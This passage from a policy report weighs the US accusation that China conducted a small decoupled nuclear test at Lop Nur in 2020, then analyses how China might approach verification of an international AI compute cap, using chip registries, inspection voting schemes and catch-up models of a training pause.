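China carried out its known underground tests in granite and other hard rock, so the figures for hard rock are probably the better guide to decoupling at Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez think the site suits decoupling because it lies in a dried-up salt lake. Even by the hard-rock figures, a muffled explosion of 1,000 tonnes would be well below the level at which the IMS could identify it.

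Hiding a test this way is still risky. Engineers must dig a large chamber deep underground and dispose of the rubble without satellites detecting the work. They cannot be sure how well the cavity will work, an uncertainty the National Academies called "a difficult technical challenge". Radioactive gas might also escape, which would be far stronger evidence of a nuclear test than a seismic signal, because neither earthquakes nor chemical explosives produce fresh fission products. The US government has not published any such evidence for June 2020.

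According to the National Academies, nuclear tests below 100 tonnes can help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, while tests of 100 to 1,000 tonnes can help designers improve or check compact warheads. If the 2020 event was a nuclear explosion barely above the permitted limit, China would have learned much less from it than from tests of these sizes.

An accident is another possibility. Rodgers and Bermudez recall an American safety test in 1957 that had an unexpected yield of 500 tonnes and forced an evacuation. A Chinese safety experiment could have gone wrong in the same way. That would still have been a banned explosion, but it would not show that China had the secret programme of weapon tests that DiNanno alleged.

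### Lop Nur and the Chinese monitoring stations

China has been building at Lop Nur. Rombach describes satellite studies covering 2020 to 2024 that found new roads, power lines, stores for high explosives and extensive tunnelling. The New York Times reported in December 2023 that drilling had resumed there, based on work by the imagery analyst Renny Babiarz.

This activity shows that China wants to be able to do more at the site, and perhaps to test quickly if other countries resume testing, but not that it has tested. Satellites have also recorded new tunnels, roads and storage buildings at the American site in Nevada and the Russian one on Novaya Zemlya. All three countries maintain some readiness to test, and permitted experiments also need tunnels and cables.

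China's monitoring stations have also raised suspicion. In 2020 the State Department accused China of blocking data from the IMS stations on its territory. Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern* described interruptions "in past years" affecting stations that detect tremors and sample the air for radioactivity. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reported that the treaty organisation disputed the claim that China had interfered with the data. A gap in the data can have innocent causes, such as a technical fault.

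Half of China's planned facilities still lacked certification in August 2025, so the network has fewer instruments near Lop Nur than its designers intended. Yeaw also complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States accepts near its own site in Nevada. If he is right, the refusal gives more reason for suspicion than the building work does, because nearby instruments would reveal little about permitted experiments but would make a small explosion much harder to hide.

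### China's denial

On 11 February 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that Washington was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. Ambassador Shen Jian told the Conference on Disarmament later that month that China had "never" violated the treaty. The ministry had also rejected the 2020 report as groundless, according to Tate (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes.

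China denied the test without commenting on the seismic signals, as Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) point out in *Nuclear Testing*, a brief from a disarmament centre in Vienna. Rombach treats the lack of a convincing explanation as a reason to take the accusation more seriously.

That is reasonable up to a point. China runs its own seismic stations and could probably show that the event was an earthquake, if it was one. But China keeps almost everything about its arsenal secret, and it might refuse to answer even a false accusation because answering one would invite others. Its past denials also give reason for doubt, since Chinese officials at first passed off the October 1993 test as an earthquake.

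### The experiment in P Tunnel

The United States is trying to get better at recognising muffled explosions. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in P Tunnel at the Nevada site (NNSA, 2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American warhead programme, said the experiment focused on decoupled (muffled) explosions, the type it says China carried out in 2020.

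In October, Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported further details from Matthew Napoli, a deputy head of the NNSA. He said that specialists had detonated a large charge in an artificial chamber 300 metres down, to simulate how a state might hide a test by hollowing out a mountain. Seismometers and accelerometers measured ground movement, and other instruments recorded low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals. The team also used radioactive tracers and took samples to track their spread, which should help show how gas from a hidden test might escape.

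Researchers will use the results to check their computer models and improve the methods that identify explosions in seismic records. That could help them interpret the 2020 recording, but they would still have to allow for differences between the rock in Nevada and at Lop Nur. They would also still lack readings from near the source, because nobody took any in 2020.

The United States carried out similar explosions in October 2023 and May 2024, and Russia and others questioned what it was doing. Washington announced the 2026 experiment on the day it happened, which is more openness than China has shown. Other governments still have to rely on Washington's statement that the explosives were chemical.

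### Talk of resuming tests

The allegations came while the United States was considering new tests. At the end of October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Within days Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin then ordered his officials to prepare options for Russian tests, though his spokesman said Russia would keep its moratorium unless the Americans broke theirs.

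DiNanno said in February that "equal basis" referred to secret Russian and Chinese tests. Yeaw said the president meant a response to the standard set by China and Russia, not huge explosions in the atmosphere. On this reading, the accusation against China would justify small American nuclear explosions. Rombach adds that a 1992 American law lets the United States resume testing if another state tests, so the accusation could also have legal uses.

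Beijing is therefore right that Washington has a motive to accuse it, but the accusation could still be true. American officials had raised concerns about Lop Nur six years before Trump's order, under presidents of both parties. Washington's motive does give other governments good reason to want evidence they can check.

According to the Arms Control Association, by September 2026 the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year towards a nuclear explosion, though Kimball believed the White House was still exploring its options. Rombach writes that under an existing presidential directive, a simple test would take six to ten months to prepare and a fully instrumented one two to three years. In October 2025 the United States cast its first vote against the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty. It was the only country to vote no, while 168 voted in favour.

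Rombach, Rusten, and Rodgers and Bermudez all warn that the United States would lose more than it gained by testing, since it already has far more test data than China. Rusten thinks China is very unlikely to resume testing openly while the United States and Russia hold back. An American test would remove that restraint on China.

### How well the ban has held

No signatory, including China, has openly carried out a nuclear explosion since 1996. But the ban did not stop China from building more weapons. American officials estimate that its stockpile grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 by early 2026.

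It is unknown whether the ban has held against very small explosions. In China's case, the public evidence shows that a small event, possibly an explosion, occurred in or near the Lop Nur region on 22 June 2020, but it does not show that the event was nuclear. If the Americans are right that it was, China's weapon designers still wanted data in 2020 they had not obtained by 1996, and China's leaders were willing to break a promise to get it as long as nobody could prove they had.

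An inspection might have answered the question, but inspectors have no right to enter China until the treaty is in force. Even then, the Americans would have needed 30 votes on the Executive Council for a case based on two faint signals and whatever intelligence they were willing to share. They would also have had to choose where to look, because inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, a square about 32 kilometres on each side, and the published positions of the two events are almost twice that distance apart.

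Timing would also have been a problem. The United States made its specific accusation more than five and a half years after the event. If American analysts needed much of that time to become confident, inspectors would have arrived too late to find anything but the longest-lasting traces underground, and they would have needed to know where to drill.

Governments could do some checking without the treaty. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that China, Russia and the United States monitor one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors, which could show whether there had been a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Biden administration also invited observers from the other four nuclear powers to the Nevada site, but Rombach reports that China and Russia declined. Such visits would cover only the experiments the host chose to show. Other countries would need seismic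 instruments close to Lop Nur to detect an undeclared explosion there, and Yeaw says China has refused to allow them.

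## What China might ask of verification under an AI compute cap

A compute cap would limit the computing power that states and companies use to train or run AI systems. No government has agreed to one, and China has never said what terms it would want. But negotiators would have to settle some of the questions that divided the test-ban talks, such as when inspectors may enter and whose evidence counts. The demands below are inferences from China's conduct in those talks, except where a named Chinese official or scholar has publicly taken the position.

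### What a cap could limit

Developers create an AI model through a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, over weeks or months. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A cap could limit the number of operations in one training run, the number of chips a country owns, or the size of a data centre.

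A limit on computing operations addresses the danger most directly, because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. It is also the hardest to check, since an inspector in a data centre can count the chips but can't see what they calculated last month. Limits on chips or buildings are easier to check, but the same chips can either train a new model or run an old one for customers.

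Some proposals therefore combine these limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². Outside monitored sites, it also bans any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which are chips made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their rated speed, they would need four years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

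Other proposals set the limit as high as 10²⁷ operations, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The figure affects verification because breaking a higher limit requires a larger, more visible cluster. The descriptions in this table come from the same paper, and the times assume that the chips run at half their rated speed.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | How the site looks from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
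|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 8 months | 640 years |
| 1,000 | Has cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 23 days | 64 years |
| 10,000 | Has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 2 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | Is difficult to hide | 6 hours | 8 months |

### How inspectors could check it

A registry of chips would be the natural starting point, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Koopmanschap and Barten think authorities could track every new chip from the factory to a data centre. Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but identified the data centres that house only 15 per cent of them. Koopmanschap and Barten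 estimate that about a million chips may be unaccounted for.

Inspectors could begin visiting declared sites now. They could count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable today, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

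It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describe six methods:

- security features built into the chips, which could record their activity
- taps on the cables that carry data between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
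- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect violators could get around the other three until engineers have made much more progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise think most methods need years of development, but estimate that engineers could design and test one type of secure processor, fitted beside existing chips, in under two years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data entering or leaving a cluster, but does not address hidden clusters. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI, according to the blog post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace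 AI development*.

Satellites can find large hidden sites. In one study based on public data, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (enough to power about 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records help less, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock, and the inspected country's utilities would have to hand over the records.

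### What China has said about governing AI

The most senior statement of China's position is *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), the president's keynote speech at an AI conference in Shanghai in July. Xi called for "a consensus-based global governance framework" and measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He also said that no single country should dominate AI and warned of "new historical injustices", according to the German broadcaster DW.

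China's Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to be the main forum. In September its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that no country or company could develop effective solutions alone (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). A month earlier another spokesman, Lin Jian, called for respect for every country's "digital sovereignty" (Xinhua, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI*, 2026). He was responding to a report that Washington planned to tell members of its AI partnership not to join similar initiatives. China made much the same case in the Geneva test ban talks, where it preferred shared institutions to the national power of the strongest state.

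MIRI's collection of quotations, chosen to show that China is willing to cooperate, contains no Chinese government statement that accepts a limit on computing power or foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. MIRI favours a treaty, so it would probably have included such statements if they existed.

Chinese scholars have gone further than officials, though those cited here do not speak for the government. According to the newsletter *World AI Conference Recap*, Chinese and foreign scientists called for red lines in AI development in the "Shanghai Consensus" of July 2025. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong calls on Chinese, American and other scientists to treat verifiable safety as a shared scientific task.

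American chip controls are the most obvious obstacle. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued for both a global slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China. Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, said Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington restricted its access to computing power. Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who think both sides in the American debate want to contain China.

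This suspicion has a nuclear precedent. In the 1940s the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites a warning drawn from this case that rivals will not consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead.

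So far China and the US have agreed only to talk. Their presidents decided in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, Tsinghua's centre for international security. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

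### An exemption for useful training runs

AI is already in wide civilian use, so China would have a far better case for exempting large training runs in science, medicine or industry from the cap than it had for exempting peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs) from the test ban. This report infers that China would ask for such an exemption, but its public language already supports the request. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind".

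China would probably meet less opposition to exemptions than it did over peaceful nuclear explosions, because the MIRI draft already allows them for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, even for runs above the general limit. The argument would be about who grants them. In the draft, the head of a technical body decides, and either the United States or China can veto the decision. China might therefore ask for automatic approval of runs for listed purposes, so that the United States could not block Chinese medical research while China approved the American equivalent.

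Other governments would worry that civilian training runs could be cover for prohibited ones, as they worried in 1996 about peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs). Any civilian nuclear charge could also be used as a bomb, but not every large training run produces a dangerous general-purpose model. A model trained only on driving footage can do little except help to drive. However, a "scientific assistant" trained on most of the internet could have the same abilities as the models the cap was meant to prevent, and a specialised biology model could also be dangerous. Under Article VIII of the test ban, an approved PNE would have to offer no military benefit, which was probably impossible, but some training runs could meet a similar condition.

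Inspectors would have to see a run's code and data to know whether it was exempt, and the MIRI draft requires developers to hand over both. The more exemptions China obtained, the more access it would have to give inspectors, so it could not easily press for both wide exemptions and weak inspections.

### Consultation, votes and managed access

In the test-ban talks, China sought compulsory consultation and a two-thirds vote before any on-site inspection. If it took the same approach to data centres, the MIRI draft would satisfy it on one point. The United States and China, at first the only members of the draft's council, would both have to agree to every "challenge" inspection, meaning a visit to a suspicious site. China could therefore veto any such inspection on its own territory, which is much stronger protection than the test ban's rule of 30 votes out of 51.

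China would probably object far more to the draft's routine checks, which would require both American and Chinese inspectors to be present at a data centre and to approve in writing any training run above 10²² operations. These inspectors would be there all the time, and in 1996 China resisted even rare emergency visits.

China might ask for staff from an international body, instead of Americans, to verify compliance, or for its own regulators to do it. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* outlines a system that relies on national regulators, in which developers prove to their own authorities that their systems are safe and an international body keeps a list of approved verification methods. This would respect "digital sovereignty", but it would give other countries little assurance that a government was itself following the rules.

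Managed access would be easier to agree on. A data centre may hold model weights, training methods and customers' private data, and anyone who copies the weights has in effect taken the model. Dong wants scientists to work out how independent checks could take place "without exposing model weights or trade secrets", which comes close to a Chinese request for managed access. Baker and colleagues have the same aim for their monitoring devices, but most of the devices are not ready. Simpler protections are available now, such as the MIRI draft's ban on inspectors taking away storage devices or data.

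Long consultations before an inspection would do more harm under a compute cap than they would have done under the test ban. Under the 24-day timetable that China proposed in Geneva, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations before inspectors set out. The owner could then copy the weights to another site, wipe the machines, and take the chips away in about ten shipping containers.

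### Accusations based on American intelligence

The MIRI draft lets governments use national technical means, which it defines to include satellites, intercepted signals and "cyber" capabilities. China would probably apply the distinction it made in 1996, accepting satellite photographs but rejecting evidence from hacking or intercepted messages.

A recent dispute shows how China might respond to such an accusation. In September 2026 three American security agencies said that Chinese developers had made "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of leading American models. They were describing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, but also defended distillation, saying that many AI companies used it.

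Export-control data would cause a new problem. American officials who enforce the chip controls want to know which Chinese companies obtain restricted chips and how. That information could also reveal an undeclared cluster, so China might see the treaty as a way to enforce an embargo against it.

An honest registry could also expose Chinese companies. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic warned in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories could exploit loopholes in American export controls and use computing power abroad. If some companies hold chips obtained in breach of those controls, declaring them would give Washington a list of violations. China could reasonably insist that nobody use treaty declarations to enforce export controls, or that the controls end when the registry begins. No Chinese official has publicly made either demand.

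The dispute over evidence would be harder to settle than it was in Geneva, because computing has no shared network like the International Monitoring System (IMS). Most of the useful evidence would come from American intelligence or from chip companies in the United States and its close partners.

### Jointly owned monitoring

China's proposal for an international satellite network failed in 1996 mainly because of its cost. A dedicated satellite network for finding data centres would also be poor value, since Epoch AI has confirmed the details of many large ones with the help of ordinary satellite images. But China might ask for shared ownership of the monitoring equipment inside data centres, and it would have a strong argument for that.

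China could suspect that American-made sensors in its data centres leak secrets, and the United States could suspect that Chinese-made ones give false readings. Joint design would address this problem. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine the equipment and analyse the results on small computing clusters that both can guard.

The demand could still be a way to delay an agreement, because the equipment may take years to develop. Other governments could judge China's intentions by whether it put engineers and money into prototypes and accepted simple inspections in the meantime.

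### A vote on one data centre

Suppose a treaty bans undeclared clusters and the United States accuses China of hiding 10,000 H100s in an industrial park. A commercial satellite photograph shows cooling towers beside a building much too small to need them. The Americans also have an intercepted message, which they refuse to show anyone. China says the building is a telecommunications centre.

Under the MIRI draft, China could veto the inspection. Negotiators might avoid that outcome by, for example, giving the decision to a council of 21 states in which the accuser and the accused cannot vote.

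1. The accuser names the building and says what it expects inspectors to find. It may cite intelligence, but must also provide some evidence that other governments can check.
2. Within a day, and without a vote, international staff put cameras at the gates and a meter on the power supply. They stay outside the building. For up to ten days nobody may take computing equipment away.
3. The two governments consult for three days, and the accused may invite inspectors in.
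4. The council votes on the fourth day. The accuser needs 10 of the 19 votes if the technical staff find that the checkable evidence is enough to justify a visit, and 13 if the case depends on secret intelligence.
5. Inspectors from other countries enter by the sixth day. They count the chips and compare them with the registry, but do not read any stored data.
6. If they find undeclared chips, the owner must switch them off or move them to a monitored site. If the council finds that the request was abusive, the accuser pays the costs and loses the right to make requests for a year.

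Suppose eight members usually side with the United States and five with China. The United States then needs two of the six undecided members if the photograph is enough, and five if it has to rely on the intercept.

This design would meet China's stated objections to secret evidence and to spying by inspectors. In Geneva, the United States worried that a violator might hide the evidence or escape notice altogether, and the cameras would make it hard to remove the chips while diplomats argued. The United States would still dislike the graded vote, having rejected a similar one in 1996 because it gave intelligence less weight. China would object to any measure that began without a vote, although this one would keep foreigners out of the building until the council had decided.

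The cameras would not stop the chips from working. At half speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about two days, before the council had met. The power meter would show that the building was using a lot of electricity, but not whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. The inspectors in the example therefore don't try to prove that a banned run took place. They look for undeclared chips, which would themselves be a violation.

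### Where the comparison fails

Seismic stations in other countries can record a nuclear explosion without anyone's permission, but a data centre's heat and electricity use are harder to distinguish from those of ordinary buildings. The test ban used inspections to back up a strong network of remote sensors. A compute cap would have to rely mostly on declarations and inspections, so the same concessions to China on access would weaken verification much more.

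A violator needs thousands of chips to start a large training run, and inspectors can count those chips in advance. They have no such advantage under the test ban. Counting chips is closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency's tracking of nuclear material than to the search for secret explosions. China's record in the test-ban talks is therefore a weaker guide to how it would respond to a chip registry than to how it would respond to an accusation of cheating.

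Unlike a ban on all nuclear explosions, a compute cap would also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, about 1,100 chips could do what 10,000 do today, and satellites would probably miss them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel should regularly revise the limits. China would presumably want a veto over these revisions, since each one could widen the inspections it had accepted.

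Another difference is that a compute cap would affect civilian facilities. The test ban restricted a few weapons laboratories in each nuclear state, while inspectors checking a compute cap might enter data centres that serve banks, hospitals and shops. China could have ordinary commercial reasons to resist these inspections, so its resistance would be weaker evidence that it was hiding something.

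The United States also has secrets to protect. Its companies own some of the world's most valuable models, and its security agencies accuse Chinese developers of extracting abilities from those models over the internet. Both would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors beside the machines that hold the weights. Scher and colleagues, who want such inspections, admit that verification could leak sensitive information. Washington might therefore ask for the same high voting thresholds and managed access that China sought in 1996. Negotiators in Geneva reached a compromise because the two governments wanted opposite things, but with data centres, both governments might prefer inspections too weak to catch a violation.

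## When China might accept an AI compute cap

In the test-ban talks, China bargained over dates as well as inspections. It promised a treaty by a distant year and kept testing until then, insisted that the treaty bind particular rivals, and signed without ratifying. If China did the same with an AI compute cap, each of these choices would probably harm the cap more than it harmed the test ban.

### Habits that could return

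China announced its target of "no later than 1996" after deciding to speed up its tests, and it stopped testing once it had finished the warhead it had planned since the 1980s. Beijing could similarly agree now to an AI compute cap starting in 2029 and spend the years until then buying chips, building data centres and training models. A trained model, like a proven warhead design, stays useful after the limit takes effect.

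China's weapon designers knew in 1986 what they needed and could estimate how many tests it would take. An AI developer can't say which training run will be the last it needs, because its rivals keep improving and each better model makes another one attractive. So although China met its testing deadline in 1996, it would have more reason to ask for a postponement of an AI compute cap.

China also wanted the test ban to take effect only once it bound India, Pakistan and Israel. Under a compute cap, China would most want to bind its rival, the United States. It might also want to bind countries where American companies could build data centres to escape the limit. Each additional country whose agreement was required could block the cap, as India's refusal blocks the test ban.

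Neither China nor the United States has ratified the test ban treaty in the thirty years since signing it. The ban has survived fairly well anyway because foreign instruments can detect any sizeable explosion without inspectors. An unratified compute cap would have no chip registry or inspections, so each government could obey it without knowing whether the other did.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

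Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of ability. By that measure, American developers have made every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by 7 months on average. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. A 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates the gap at 3 to 12 months.

The gap between Chinese and American AI looks smaller when measured by test scores. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fourth in the world, three points behind the best American model. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A few points can still represent months of work. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight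 models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

The gap also varies by skill. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers measured, among other things, whether an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Yet three months later a model from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, came second in a different cybersecurity ranking, according to 박. Cyberattack ability is among the things governments would most want a cap to restrain, so a small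 average gap could mislead them.

American export controls still limit China's access to the best chips. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, partly because of the controls, the state of China's own chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. This is compatible with October's good results, since developers may have trained those models on chips they already had, and a shortage would mainly affect the next generation.

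### Why China might refuse

A cap that froze each country's stock of chips could make China's lag permanent, because the United States would keep its larger share for as long as the agreement lasted. Critics of the test ban made the same complaint about arsenals, and the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for a similar reason. According to one of the works that Hatz reviews, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and the major powers are unlikely to reach a comparable agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability would mean.

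Chinese leaders could also accept the test ban because, as Lewis argued, they thought a small arsenal was enough to deter an attack. It is hard to see a similar point at which China would have enough AI compute, since it wants AI for its whole economy. If Beijing believes its developers are catching up, it also has reason to wait, since it would be in a stronger position to negotiate later.

### Why China might join

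In 1996 China accepted a test ban that one of its own weapons physicists expected to constrain it more than any other nuclear power. In return it got a limit on its strongest rival and avoided near-total isolation.

A compute cap could offer China a better deal than the test ban did, depending on what the cap limited. The test ban let the United States keep its existing warheads and the data from its tests. An equal ceiling on training runs would stop American companies from using their largest clusters for a single run, while Chinese companies could still grow until they reached it. China's lag would tend to shrink. The United States would keep an advantage in running experiments and serving customers, because both also need chips. It would also keep an advantage in any models it had already trained above the ceiling.

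International pressure would probably matter less than in 1996, when 158 governments voted for the test ban. No comparable majority supports a compute cap, and many developing countries might sympathise with a Chinese refusal as long as American chip controls continue. China's decision would therefore depend more on how the cap affected the United States.

China has more reason to join if the ceilings are equal than if the cap freezes chips. Either way, it has an incentive to wait to sign until its developers have nearly reached the ceiling.

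### How a follower catches up

A late agreement would be useful only if neither side could quickly overtake the other in secret. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this problem for a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements of the United States and China, though the six-month lag is close to Epoch AI's average for the two countries.

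In the model, the follower improves through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it helps a lot while the follower is far behind and very little when it has almost caught up.

In a simplified version, suppose the follower is 100 points behind, diffusion closes 13.2 per cent of the gap each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points.

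- At first the follower gains 16.6 points a month. If the leader moves at the same speed, the follower stays six months behind.
- If the leader stops, the follower slows down as it approaches. With 50 points to go it gains 10 a month, and with 10 to go it gains fewer than 5.
- It draws level after 12 months, twice its original lag.

This catch-up time is ln(1 + δG/a) / δ, where G is the gap, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a is the follower's own monthly progress. In Gan's full model, the follower's research also speeds up over time, but the catch-up time is still 12 months because Gan set the model to match that figure, which comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

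If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so each year of the pause could double that speed. A follower that cheats later has more computing power to cover the same distance. It needs 12 months if it starts at once, 8.6 if it starts after a year and 5.7 after two.

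If the follower runs a secret programme, the leader has to discover it and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. The less time the leader has to do this, the better the two countries' monitoring needs to be.

### Where the 18.9 months come from

Gan then asks how long both governments would be willing to pay for enough monitoring. The answer depends on how much each values four possible outcomes:

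| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the other country does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

A government that cheats successfully gets 3.2, while one that is caught ends up in a race worth 1.0. If the chance of discovery is 32 per cent, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. A chance of about one in three is therefore enough to deter a government that thinks this way. The other side would still not be very safe, since a government that did cheat would succeed about two times in three.

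Discoveries in the model happen at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. The chance of at least one discovery in *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is 0.383. To reach that chance, monitoring must produce an average of 0.032 discoveries a month if 12 months are available, or 0.067 if 5.7 months are available.

Each country gains 1.5 if both pause instead of racing. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 times *m*, the number of discoveries a month, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. That much monitoring deters cheating only if the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. In the example, the follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause.

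The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would agree to pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
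| The countries are equal in models and computing power, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both do the same safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |

The main example also assumes a planned three-year pause and a fixed 12-month window for the leader's own cheating. Gan says no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, which determine the payoffs. The example treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive success in itself. But in the same scenario, the leader restarts on schedule after three years and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If only that final goal mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

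Gan counts the money and effort spent on monitoring, but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. This omission is especially relevant to China, which treated spying as the main drawback of inspection during the Geneva talks. If China did so again, it would accept less monitoring than the model predicts, and the agreement would fail sooner.

The 18.9-month figure is therefore not a forecast, but the direction of the result is more dependable. If chips keep accumulating during a pause, cheating takes less time even though neither country appears to have moved. Limiting the growth of chip stocks as well as training would slow this effect.

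The model also suggests that China would be more willing to sign near parity, when the agreement may be harder to rely on because each side would have less time to respond to the other's cheating. If China had as much computing power as the United States but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Ending chip controls, which China would probably demand as part of a deal, would move the two countries toward parity.

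### A cap of 10²⁶ operations

Unlike Gan's pause, which stops all work on stronger models, a compute cap would still let developers build them by finding ways to get more from the same number of operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that such improvements make computing power about six times as effective each year.

Suppose the United States and China agree at the end of 2026 to limit every training run to 10²⁶ operations. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, then two years later a developer could stay within the cap and train a model that would have needed 36 times as many operations, or 3.6 × 10²⁷, when the agreement was made.

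The gain also makes cheating easier if the cap is meant to prevent models of a given ability. The last column of this table uses H100 chips running at half their rated speed.

| Years after the agreement | Value of a 10²⁶ run in 2026 operations | Operations needed to match a 2026 run of 10²⁶ | Time 1,000 H100s would need to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 6.4 years |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 13 months |
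| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2 months |
| 5 | 7.8 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 × 10²² | 7 hours |

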